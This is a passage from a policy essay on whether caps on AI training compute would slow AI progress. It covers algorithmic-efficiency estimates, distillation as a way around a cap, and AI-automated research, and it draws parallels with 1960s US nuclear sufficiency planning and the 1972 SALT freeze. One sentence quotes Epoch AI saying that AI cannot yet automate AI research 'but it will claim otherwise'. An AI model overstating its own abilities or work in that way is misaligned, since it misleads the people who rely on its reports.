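Measured in hours, the gap would grow. If the leader had a 27-hour horizon, a follower six months behind would have a horizon of about 8.5 hours. A year later, with the same delay, the figures would be 270 and 85 hours. The difference would have grown from about 19 hours, or half a working week, to 185 hours, or more than a month of full-time work. A government would think it was keeping pace if it measured the race in months, but would feel further behind every year if it measured the longest project its AI could complete.

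Followers can keep up by reading published research and by training their models on the leaders' outputs, a practice called distillation. A state that stays close in this way hasn't shown that it could get the same results from its own compute, so a small gap between leaders and followers is poor evidence that returns to compute have fallen.

### How much of the progress came from compute?

Developers used more compute every year, but they also improved their algorithms, gathered better data and learned how to do reinforcement learning. A newer model usually benefits from all of these. Steady improvement across the record of released models could therefore hide falling returns to compute, with better methods making up the difference.

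A simple calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to some power b. The horizon grows tenfold a year and raw training compute grows fivefold. If better methods multiply the value of each FLOP by a factor of a every year, then

10 = (5 × a)^b, so b = log 10 / log (5a)

The same tenfold growth in the horizon is compatible with very different values:

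| Yearly gain from better methods (a) | Exponent (b) | Effect on the horizon of ten times the compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43 | 27 times as long |
| 2.8-fold | 0.87 | 7.5 times as long |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 3.9 times as long |
| 100-fold | 0.37 | 2.3 times as long |

If methods hadn't improved, b would be above 1 and each added FLOP would lengthen the horizon by more than the one before. With the 2.8-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume, returns are already falling. In the last row, ten times the compute only slightly more than doubles the horizon, and a state might give up that increase for an agreement. The dates and scores of released models are the same in every row.

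The calculation leaves out inference-time compute, which has also grown, so training compute may account for even less of the growth in horizons. Plotting horizons directly against training compute doesn't isolate its effect either, because the models with the most compute are mostly also the newest, so some of the effect of better methods shows up as an effect of compute. This limitation applies to an analysis cited by Fogelson and colleagues, which found a power law between horizons and training compute, with some of the horizons inferred from benchmark scores.

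To separate the two, researchers would need models built at the same time with the same methods but very different amounts of compute. Developers seldom release such sets at the frontier, where a single training run is extremely expensive. They run smaller experiments of this kind internally, so a leading developer may have a much better idea than any government of what it would lose under a cap.

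## Efficiency estimates: what a fixed compute cap holds back

A cap on training compute would hold back only the AI progress that comes from compute, not the progress that comes from better algorithms and data. Researchers use several methods to estimate how much each contributes, and their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Separating methods from compute

If a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for a certain model from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ FLOP, the efficiency gain is tenfold, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run with that algorithm has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP.

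The simplest way to measure such gains is to track how the least compute any model needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time. Few models have published figures for both compute and performance, so one unusual pair can distort the result. Anson Ho gives an example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

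The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for 230 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), predicting each one's loss from its size, amount of training text and date. The effect of the date represents improvement in methods. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year (2^(12/8)). Gundlach and colleagues used this figure in their convergence model.

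The statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can misattribute the effect of one to the other. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls this objection potentially devastating and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

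Even so, several later estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training. Its median across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and its weighted average was about 60-fold. Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2- to 50-fold. At the lower end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined one estimate based on inference with three based on training and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

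Anson Ho finds it hard to explain his own estimate that training efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's training would be nearly a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models' designs are not that different. One explanation is that most of the gain came from better data. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate text aimed at the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data, including practice problems for reinforcement learning. A compute cap would restrict little of this. The other explanation is that some algorithms help more at larger scale.

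### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations by training small models with and without them. Most improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The innovations and the switch from LSTMs (older networks that read text one token at a time) to transformers together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Both are far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023.

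Much of the difference disappears if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, as it did in these experiments. According to Anson Ho's reading, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. The researchers extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, and credit the switch to transformers with a 352-fold gain. Hoffmann's better split between model size and text multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

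That is 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the older estimate. Spread evenly over eleven years, 22,000-fold would be 2.5-fold a year, so the two estimates are closer than they look. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been just 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. The extrapolation is very long, though, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the budgets the researchers wanted to explain.

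If they are right, some of what looks like progress in algorithms is really an effect of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer never changed its transformer design but used more compute every year, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM. It wouldn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A cap would stop this kind of gain by stopping the growth in compute.

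New inventions would still raise efficiency under a cap, possibly abruptly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. Discovering such an algorithm under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have the same effect as raising the cap a thousandfold overnight. Efficiency might therefore change little for years and then jump, which would be harder for a treaty to handle than steady growth.

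### Why the price of AI falls faster

AI is getting cheaper to use much faster than most of these estimates suggest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond with an OpenAI model cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

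These are the costs of running a finished model. They can fall because chips get cheaper, competition cuts profit margins, or a model needs fewer tokens to reach an answer, and none of these makes training more efficient. Roodman and Bye suspect that pricing contributes a lot to the early declines. The cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until others catch up.

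Developers can use more compute to train a model so that it takes less compute to run. By Hoffmann's formula, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.4 times as much text. It then takes half as much compute per token to run, but 21 percent more compute to train. A model a quarter of the optimal size takes almost three times as much compute to train as the optimal one. A cap on training compute would leave developers near the cap less room to do this.

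*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of better algorithms on prices. It uses only open-weight models, to limit the effect of profit margins, and divides out the falling price of hardware. The remaining price decline is about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this is close to the eight-month halving time and to a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because the halving time is for training models and the price data cover only running them.

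### A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP over time

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, a permitted run is equivalent to one of

10²⁵ × g^t FLOP

with the methods in use at signing. It equals a run ten times larger when g^t = 10, which happens after

t = 1 / log₁₀ g years

At 2.8-fold a year, log₁₀ g is 0.447 and the answer is 2.2 years. Other estimates give very different answers:

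| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Time until a capped run equals one ten times larger | Effective compute of a capped run after five years, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, models at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 8.8 years | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, growing compute | 3.1 years | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.8-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.2 years | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
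| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess | 1 year | 10³⁰ |
| 16-fold | Scher's median | 10 months | 10³¹ |

At Anson Ho's rate, the cap would be out of date by the time some signatories ratified it. At the slowest rate, it would hold for most of a decade. That rate comes from models far smaller than the cap would allow, but it gives some idea of what could happen if most efficiency gains stopped when compute stopped growing.

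Scher's figure applies to catch-up progress, the decline in the compute needed to match what someone has already done. It is relevant at first because the largest training runs have already passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers under the cap would start by trying to match existing models. After that, they would have no existing model to match, and progress might be slower.

The cap would still slow the growth of effective compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute is still growing fivefold a year. If efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year without a cap and 2.8-fold with one. On a logarithmic scale, the cap removes 61 percent of the growth. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the cap removes 41 percent.

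Estimates based on time horizons are similar. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. If that held under a cap, a horizon that had been doubling every 131 days would double about every 285 days, or nine months. Ho and colleagues instead estimated how fast capability rose at a fixed training budget. Their median was 0.4 units a year on a scale where one unit corresponds to a roughly 40-fold longer horizon. At that rate, horizons would grow a little over fourfold a year, doubling about every six months. This figure is very rough, because their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. Still, both calculations suggest that progress under a cap could continue at roughly METR's original seven-month doubling time.

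A government would give up less by signing a compute cap if its own models would keep improving under it. But the cap would also be less useful for keeping a rival below some dangerous level of capability.

### Distillation and existing models

Distillation complicates both the estimates and the cap. DistilBERT, an early example that Anson Ho describes, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger language model, BERT, with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so distillation can look like a 30-fold gain in efficiency even though someone first had to train the larger model.

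Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP already exist, so developers could use distillation to get around a cap at that level. At DistilBERT's ratio, a developer could pass on most of the abilities of a 10²⁶-FLOP model in a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well within the cap. That ratio may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger and do much more varied work, but a much smaller saving would still be enough. If nobody had ever exceeded the cap, distillation could spread the abilities of the best models to developers with much less compute, but it wouldn't let a 10²⁵-FLOP run surpass them.

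A treaty could close this gap by counting the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total, or by forbidding developers to train on the outputs of models above the cap. Both rules would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have to establish where a developer's training text came from, and someone outside the treaty might supply it. Open-weight models make this especially hard because a developer can generate text with its own copy without anyone else knowing.

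### Would a cap slow research too?

The calculations above assume that a cap wouldn't affect the search for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues think it might slow that search substantially. An algorithm whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, or even do worse than the method it should replace, so researchers who can't do large training runs may never discover how good it is. A University of Chicago team similarly reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

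But a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would still allow large experiments. The transformer already had a sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a ten-billionth of the cap. Chinchilla, the model that confirmed Hoffmann's advice, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The cap would therefore have allowed the experiments behind the two innovations that account for most of the measured gains.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at much tighter limits. He cataloged 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half of them would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2 (2019), or under a cap that limited hardware to the capacity of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However,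 the count gives minor tweaks and major breakthroughs equal weight, so the blocked half could have produced most of the gains. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations has also doubled every year, so a fixed cap would block more of them over time.

AI systems now do a growing share of this research, which could speed up progress on a fixed amount of compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI considered whether AI could automate AI research yet and answered, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." If it becomes possible, the speedup will depend largely on whether cheap AI labor can make up for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In one, labor and compute are good substitutes, but in the other, which accounts for the growing size of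 frontier experiments, extra labor achieves almost nothing without extra compute.

A cap on individual runs might weaken that second result. If no run may use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, researchers don't need to know what works at 10²⁷, so the experiments that matter to them stop getting larger. They can also buy more chips and run more of these experiments each year. Under a cap on hardware, experiments would compete with all other uses of the same chips.

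Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in either compute or human staff. More efficient AI means that the same chips can run more AI researchers, who can then find further efficiency gains. But good ideas get harder to find, so the process speeds up only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff at AI companies gives the return:

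0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are in natural logarithms per year. For progress to accelerate, the return must be above 1, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. AI must also take over new kinds of research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't limit progress, a condition Tadepalli finds easier to meet. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration.

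The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth accelerated, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each as a separate bottleneck, alongside human labor and the compute needed to run AI researchers.

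Anson Ho expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, but would still give roughly a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year once AI has automated AI research. A run at the 10²⁵ cap would then be equivalent to one of 10³⁰ FLOP, and no review procedure that takes a year could keep up.

### Keeping a cap's meaning

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as efficiency rises. To offset gains of 2.8-fold a year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ after one year and 5.8 × 10²² after five. Inspectors would at first have to look for runs that use about 16,000 H100 chips for a week, and after five years for runs that use sixteen chips for six weeks. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the cap after five years would be 10²⁰ FLOP, which sixteen chips can do in less than two hours. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that continued progress would eventually make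 compute-based controls infeasible, for instance if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The parties would also have to agree on how fast the ceiling should fall. If they planned for 2.8-fold annual efficiency gains and the true rate was tenfold, permitted runs would have almost 600 times the intended effective compute after five years. If the true rate was 1.3-fold, permitted runs would have about 1/46 of the intended effective compute, and the parties would have given up far more capability than they agreed to.

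They could avoid a fixed schedule by reviewing the ceiling periodically. If they reviewed it every two years, the effective compute of a permitted run would grow about eightfold between reviews at the slower of those two planning rates, 2.8-fold a year, and 100-fold at the faster, tenfold a year. Reviewers would also need to measure efficiency, and the estimates above rely on public information about released models. States would have reason to hide their best methods, to keep them from rivals and to avoid a lower ceiling. Testing those methods in small runs could miss the gains that appear only at scale.

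Limits on research would address the cause of the drift. But if eight chips are enough for half of the innovations Barnett cataloged, inspectors would have to monitor small research groups and individual employees, and AI systems that do research would add to the work. A cap on total hardware would be easier to check. It would limit how many experiments and AI researchers a country could run at once, which might slow efficiency gains without anyone having to decide which research to ban. This cap too would have to fall over time, because better methods would let the same chips train more capable models every year.

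## Damage calculations: how nuclear planners decided what was enough

A state that agrees to a fixed compute cap has to keep reconsidering how much capability it needs, because better methods get more capability from the same compute. Robert McNamara's Pentagon faced a similar decision about nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and much of the paperwork is now public. His analysts could estimate what each additional warhead would destroy, but he couldn't determine from those estimates how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union.

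### How the analysts calculated damage

The analysts counted only "delivered" warheads, those that would explode over their targets. A missile delivers its warhead if it is ready to fire, survives a Soviet first strike, works properly and gets past any defenses. If the chances of these four things were, say, 90, 70, 80 and 90 percent, a force of 1,000 single-warhead missiles would deliver about 450 warheads.

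They then converted warheads of different sizes to a common unit, the equivalent megaton:

equivalent megatons = n × Y^(2/3)

Here n is the number of warheads and Y is the yield of each in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). The exponent is below one because a blast expands in three dimensions while a city covers only two. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *US Nuclear War Plan*, a one-megaton warhead has ten times the yield of a 100-kiloton warhead but destroys only about 4.6 times the area. Ten 50-kiloton warheads count as 1.4 equivalent megatons, but their combined yield is only half a megaton. A limit on total megatons would therefore have missed much of the gain from using smaller warheads.

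Finally, the analysts assigned warheads to cities so as to kill as many people as possible. McNamara's December 1964 memo, published by the National Security Archive, shows why this produced diminishing returns. The ten largest Soviet cities had 25 percent of the country's industrial capacity, and the next ten had 11 percent. The cities ranked 101st to 200th together had only 9 percent. Beyond about 850 delivered warheads, each additional one would fall on a city of fewer than 20,000 people.

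### What each doubling added

The memo gives these estimates for one-megaton warheads, assuming a Soviet population of 240 million with little protection from fallout. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Delivered warheads | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
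| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% | 38,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% | 23,000 |

Industrial damage clearly reaches a plateau. Successive doublings from 100 to 1,600 warheads add 15, 9, 3 and 3 percentage points. The same doublings add 21, 22, 26 and 24 million deaths, so the death toll rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of warheads. McNamara saw rapidly diminishing returns beyond 400 warheads. Industrial damage does flatten around that number, but deaths show no sharp bend there, even though each additional warhead kills fewer people than the one before.

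The estimates for fiscal 1969 were higher but also showed diminishing returns. According to the State Department, 100 equivalent megatons would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Doubling the attack would raise deaths to 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry.

McNamara's analysts also calculated the effects of a Soviet attack on the United States with ten-megaton warheads. The first 100 would kill 42 percent of Americans, largely because the ten largest US cities held a quarter of the population, compared with 8 percent for the ten largest Soviet cities. But industrial damage would keep rising, from 39 percent with 100 warheads to 50 percent with 200, 61 percent with 400 and 71 percent with 800. A Soviet planner using the same method would therefore have seen no plateau in industrial damage at 400 warheads.

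All these figures depend on how the calculation treats fire. The Natural Resources Defense Council modeled an attack on Russian cities by the 192 warheads, each of 475 kilotons, on one fully loaded Trident submarine. It estimated 18 million deaths if everyone was in a reinforced-concrete building, 35 million with a standard blast model and 54 million with a model of mass fires. Using the radius of such fires and 1999 population data, it found that 51 of these warheads could threaten a quarter of Russia's population. Those warheads total about 31 equivalent megatons, whereas McNamara's table gives about 330 for killing a quarter of the Soviet population. Although the countries and methods differ, the gap is so wide that "enough" clearly depended on the damage model too.

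### How much destruction would deter?

The Secretary of Defense admitted in the 1964 memo that nobody could say precisely how much damage would deter an attack. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry would be enough. The Natural Resources Defense Council dates this wording to a November 1962 memo to President Kennedy. The 1964 memo gives a quarter of the population as 55 million people, but its damage table uses a population of 240 million, a quarter of which is 60 million.

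Later versions required less. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, gives the original standard as 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011). McNamara later lowered it to 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. The 1964 damage table shows how much these choices mattered:

| Version of the standard | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Delivered warheads needed, by the 1964 table |
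|---|---|---|---|
| Original standard, according to Krepon | 25–30% | two-thirds | 330–470 |
| Memos of November 1962 and December 1964 | 25% | more than two-thirds | about 330 |
| In use by January 1968 | 20–25% | 50% | 220–330 |

If the last standard had counted only industry, it would have required only 100 warheads. A nationwide Soviet shelter program would have raised the number of warheads needed to kill a quarter of the population from about 330 to 560. By fiscal 1979, the Pentagon had again restated the requirement, this time as the ability to destroy at least 200 major Soviet cities.

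In 1959, the Navy argued for a much smaller force. It held that the United States needed to be able to destroy only 100 to 200 Soviet cities in retaliation, and that 45 Polaris submarines could do most of this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005). The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) reports that McNamara rejected a minimum deterrent based on submarines. The Navy's proposal would have given it the main nuclear role at the Air Force's expense, so each service had an institutional interest in how large a force was judged to be enough.

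### Where the 1,000 missiles came from

The United States settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main land-based nuclear weapon. That number doesn't follow from the damage table. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that McNamara chose "a number that Congress would find acceptably large". McNamara couldn't show that it was strategically necessary, and critics thought fewer would do. But Bundy, quoted by Krepon, says the alternatives that mattered politically were the Air Force's, which ranged from 2,400 to 10,000 missiles.

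William Kaufmann, who advised McNamara, gave a similar account in an interview published by the National Security Archive. As far as he knew, the figure "came out of the hat". He thought it was a negotiated number, reached after McNamara had first agreed to 1,400 and then to 1,200. Kaufmann called assured destruction a "white lie" meant mainly to fend off the Air Force. McNamara kept asking him when buying more missiles would stop making sense, and none of his answers satisfied McNamara.

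McNamara and Alain Enthoven settled on a rule that bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles should each be able to deliver 400 equivalent megatons on their own. The shape of the damage curve helped justify the figure of 400, but not the need for that capacity three times over. Kaufmann added that the rule happened to provide enough warheads for the existing war plan, which didn't change.

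The 1964 memo offers some support for a number near 1,000. It calculated that 540 Minuteman launchers could by themselves attack about 150 cities, which had a quarter of the Soviet Union's population and two-thirds of its industry. If the Soviets defended 15 cities against missiles and used 300 of their own to attack Minuteman, the requirement rose to 950. A cautious planner might therefore have wanted about 1,000. However, 640 Polaris missiles could also attack those cities under expected conditions, and the United States planned to have 656 of those as well.

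Even after a Soviet first strike, the missiles that the government had already approved could kill 105 million people and destroy 78 percent of Soviet industry. This was far more than the standard required, even without counting the bombers. The bombers' roughly 600 additional weapons would have killed 10 to 15 million more people but destroyed only another one or two percent of industry. These calculations gave McNamara a strong argument against buying more missiles, though they didn't determine how many he had to buy.

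### Counterforce and damage limitation

Assured destruction required the United States to threaten cities, which can't move and don't increase in number when the other side adds warheads. Counterforce meant attacking the enemy's weapons instead. Damage limitation, a related aim, meant reducing American deaths in a war by destroying Soviet weapons before launch, shooting them down or sheltering the population.

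In 1962, McNamara publicly favored attacking military forces and sparing cities. The Air Force could use this policy to justify larger budgets, because it could always add targets. Kaufmann recalled a national list of more than 40,000 targets, some of which needed three or four warheads. McNamara switched to assured destruction in December 1963 but did not change the war plan, in which only 18 percent of weapons were aimed at cities and industry.

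Counterforce also has diminishing returns while the enemy's forces stay the same. Suppose each warhead has an independent 70 percent chance of destroying a missile silo. Against 1,000 silos, the first thousand warheads would destroy 700, the second thousand another 210, and the third only 63. But if the enemy then builds another thousand silos, the next thousand warheads can again destroy 700.

The enemy can also make its silos harder to destroy. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, notes that a missile of moderate accuracy and yield may threaten a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch of pressure, but probably not one built to withstand 2,000. The attacker then has a reason to build more accurate missiles, even if it already has more than enough warheads for every city.

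The number of Soviet missiles grew quickly. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* estimated that the Soviet Union had between 310 and 364 long-range land-based missile launchers in 1966. By 1970 it had 1,440. At two warheads per launcher, an American counterforce planner would have needed at most about 730 delivered warheads in 1966 and 2,880 in 1970. The number needed to destroy Soviet cities would have changed little over the same period unless the Soviets built effective defenses.

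Spending on damage limitation also had diminishing returns. The 1964 memo considered a war in which the Soviets delayed attacking cities until after the United States had struck their military targets. It estimated that 163 million Americans would die with no new spending on damage limitation, and 120 million with $5 billion spent on fallout shelters. A mixed program of shelters, defenses and missiles would reduce deaths to 82 million for $10 billion, 59 million for $20 billion and 41 million for $30 billion. By these estimates, the first $5 billion would save 43 million people and the last $10 billion would save 18 million.

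Those gains assumed that the Soviets would not respond. McNamara expected that they could offset the defenses with more missiles, at substantially less cost. In his proposals for fiscal 1968, the two sides' costs were closer. A light defense of US cities would cost about $10 billion to develop and build, and a heavier one about $20 billion. The Soviets could restore their ability to retaliate with 200 mobile missiles against the light defense or 650 against the heavier one, spending roughly as much as the US in each case. McNamara rejected the aim of keeping American deaths very low whatever the Soviets did, because it was probably unattainable.

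The Department of Defense's *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* judged that even a much larger missile force could not reliably destroy hardened, dispersed Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* reports that earlier government studies had predicted very high casualties even if the United States struck first, and that Kennedy concluded the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". These findings gave Washington a reason for restraint that had little to do with how many Soviet cities it could destroy, because spending more on weapons would not let it escape retaliation.

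### The critics of assured destruction

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had helped establish the distinction between weapons a country owns and weapons that survive a first strike. In RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy*, he complained that terms such as "assured destruction capability" were full of ambiguities. The complaint was fair, because people often mistook assured destruction, a way to decide how many weapons to buy, for a plan to use them. The unchanged war plan shows how much the two differed.

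Wohlstetter also disputed that the Soviet Union built weapons mainly in response to American ones. In *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), Zarate and Sokolski quote the historian Michael Howard's view that Wohlstetter "tore to pieces" this idea and showed that the Soviets had their own agenda. If Wohlstetter was right, American restraint would not by itself persuade Moscow to stop building weapons.

The CIA's forecasting record gives his side some support. In 1965, it doubted that the Soviets would try to match the number of American missiles and bombers, and expected them to have 400 to 700 long-range land-based missiles by 1970. They built more than twice the upper estimate. But this doesn't establish the Soviets' motives. McNamara thought they were trying to protect their ability to retaliate against a much larger American force, and that goal would also have required many more missiles.

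Critics also objected that a threat to destroy cities might not be believable. James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973, argued that the threat would have almost no credibility in most situations short of an attack on American cities, especially against a country that could retaliate in kind. He wanted options for smaller attacks on military targets. Paul Nitze, a longtime defense official, described how the Soviets might exploit this weakness. They could destroy most American land-based missiles with a small share of their own warheads and keep the rest aimed at American cities. A president might then be afraid to retaliate, and that prospect could give Moscow leverage in a crisis.

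Leitenberg contrasts this with the views of Bundy, the physicist Richard Garwin and others, who doubted that such an attack would work. Even if it did, they argued, Soviet leaders could not count on an American president to hold back, so an assured ability to retaliate was enough. In 1983, a commission appointed by President Reagan accepted that land-based missiles might be vulnerable as long as other parts of the force were not. The commission's position fits the argument for assured destruction, but it doesn't answer Schlesinger's concern about threats a president would be reluctant to carry out.

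The critics were right that the damage curve measured only one use of nuclear weapons. Payne later broadened this objection in *How Much is Enough*, arguing that planners were wrongly confident that they could work out what deters an enemy by counting weapons against a list of targets. But the critics' alternatives made it harder to say when a country could stop building.

### Building past the flat part

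By the time McNamara wrote his 1964 memo, the United States already had far more than 400 warheads. Time magazine estimated in 1963 that it had more than 7,000 strategic warheads. McNamara said in 1967 that the forces on alert alone carried over 2,200 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each. According to Krepon, the two superpowers built over 100,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

Some of the excess was insurance against a first strike or against defenses. Kaufmann recalled that planners responded to Moscow's missile defenses by assigning perhaps 60 warheads to use up the interceptors and another 40 to destroy the targets. If the defenses worked less well than expected, most of the 100 warheads would get through.

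Insurance explains only part of the buildup. Richard Nixon adopted "sufficiency" as a planning principle in 1969, but by 1974 Schlesinger wanted American and Soviet forces to be essentially equivalent and to look that way to other countries. That required the United States to roughly match the Soviet arsenal, even if the extra weapons wouldn't let either side do much more damage.

The decision to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles held, but McNamara's fiscal 1968 plan called for putting multiple warheads on 400 of them. It also called for replacing the missiles on 31 submarines with Poseidon, which also carried multiple warheads. Sufficiency had helped him limit the number of missiles, but the number of warheads kept growing.

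The number of weapons planners needed therefore depended on the weapons' purpose as well as on physics. A few hundred delivered warheads could destroy most Soviet industry, but a force meant to disarm the Soviet Union had to grow with the number of Soviet missiles. Even if AI planners could show that capability was levelling off as compute grew, they would also have to decide what they needed it for.

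## Negotiating records: did sufficiency produce the SALT agreements?

The United States stopped adding long-range land-based missiles in the late 1960s, though no agreement required it to. It had 1,054 by then, made up of the 1,000 Minutemen that McNamara had settled on and 54 older Titans. The Soviet Union kept building, overtook it within a few years, and in May 1972 accepted a freeze on both sides. This sequence is consistent with each government deciding in turn that it had enough, but declassified American records show that officials in Washington had several other reasons for wanting a freeze, and that some expected it to keep the United States ahead.

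### The ceilings of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement. Its text, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), barred both countries from starting new fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles after 1 July, but let them finish those under construction. Each could add launchers on submarines up to a set maximum if it dismantled an equal number of older launchers.

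| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, finished or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, finished or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed, with replacement | 710 on 44 submarines | 950 on 62 submarines |

Sources disagree on whether the Soviet Union had 1,607 or 1,618 land-based launchers. The correct number can't be found in the agreement, which bans new construction without stating how many land-based launchers either side has. The narrative published with the agreement estimates 1,618, and the Defense Department's history *SALT II* uses the same number. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) gives 1,607. The higher figure has better support, but it is an American estimate, and the gap is less than 1 percent.

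The Soviet Union could therefore keep 38 percent more launchers than the United States. The United States could accept this partly because the freeze did not cover bombers, and it had 576 of them in 1969, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). The freeze also did not limit mobile land-based missiles or the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides could replace old missiles with better ones as long as no silo grew by more than 10 to 15 percent.

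### What Nixon meant by "sufficiency"

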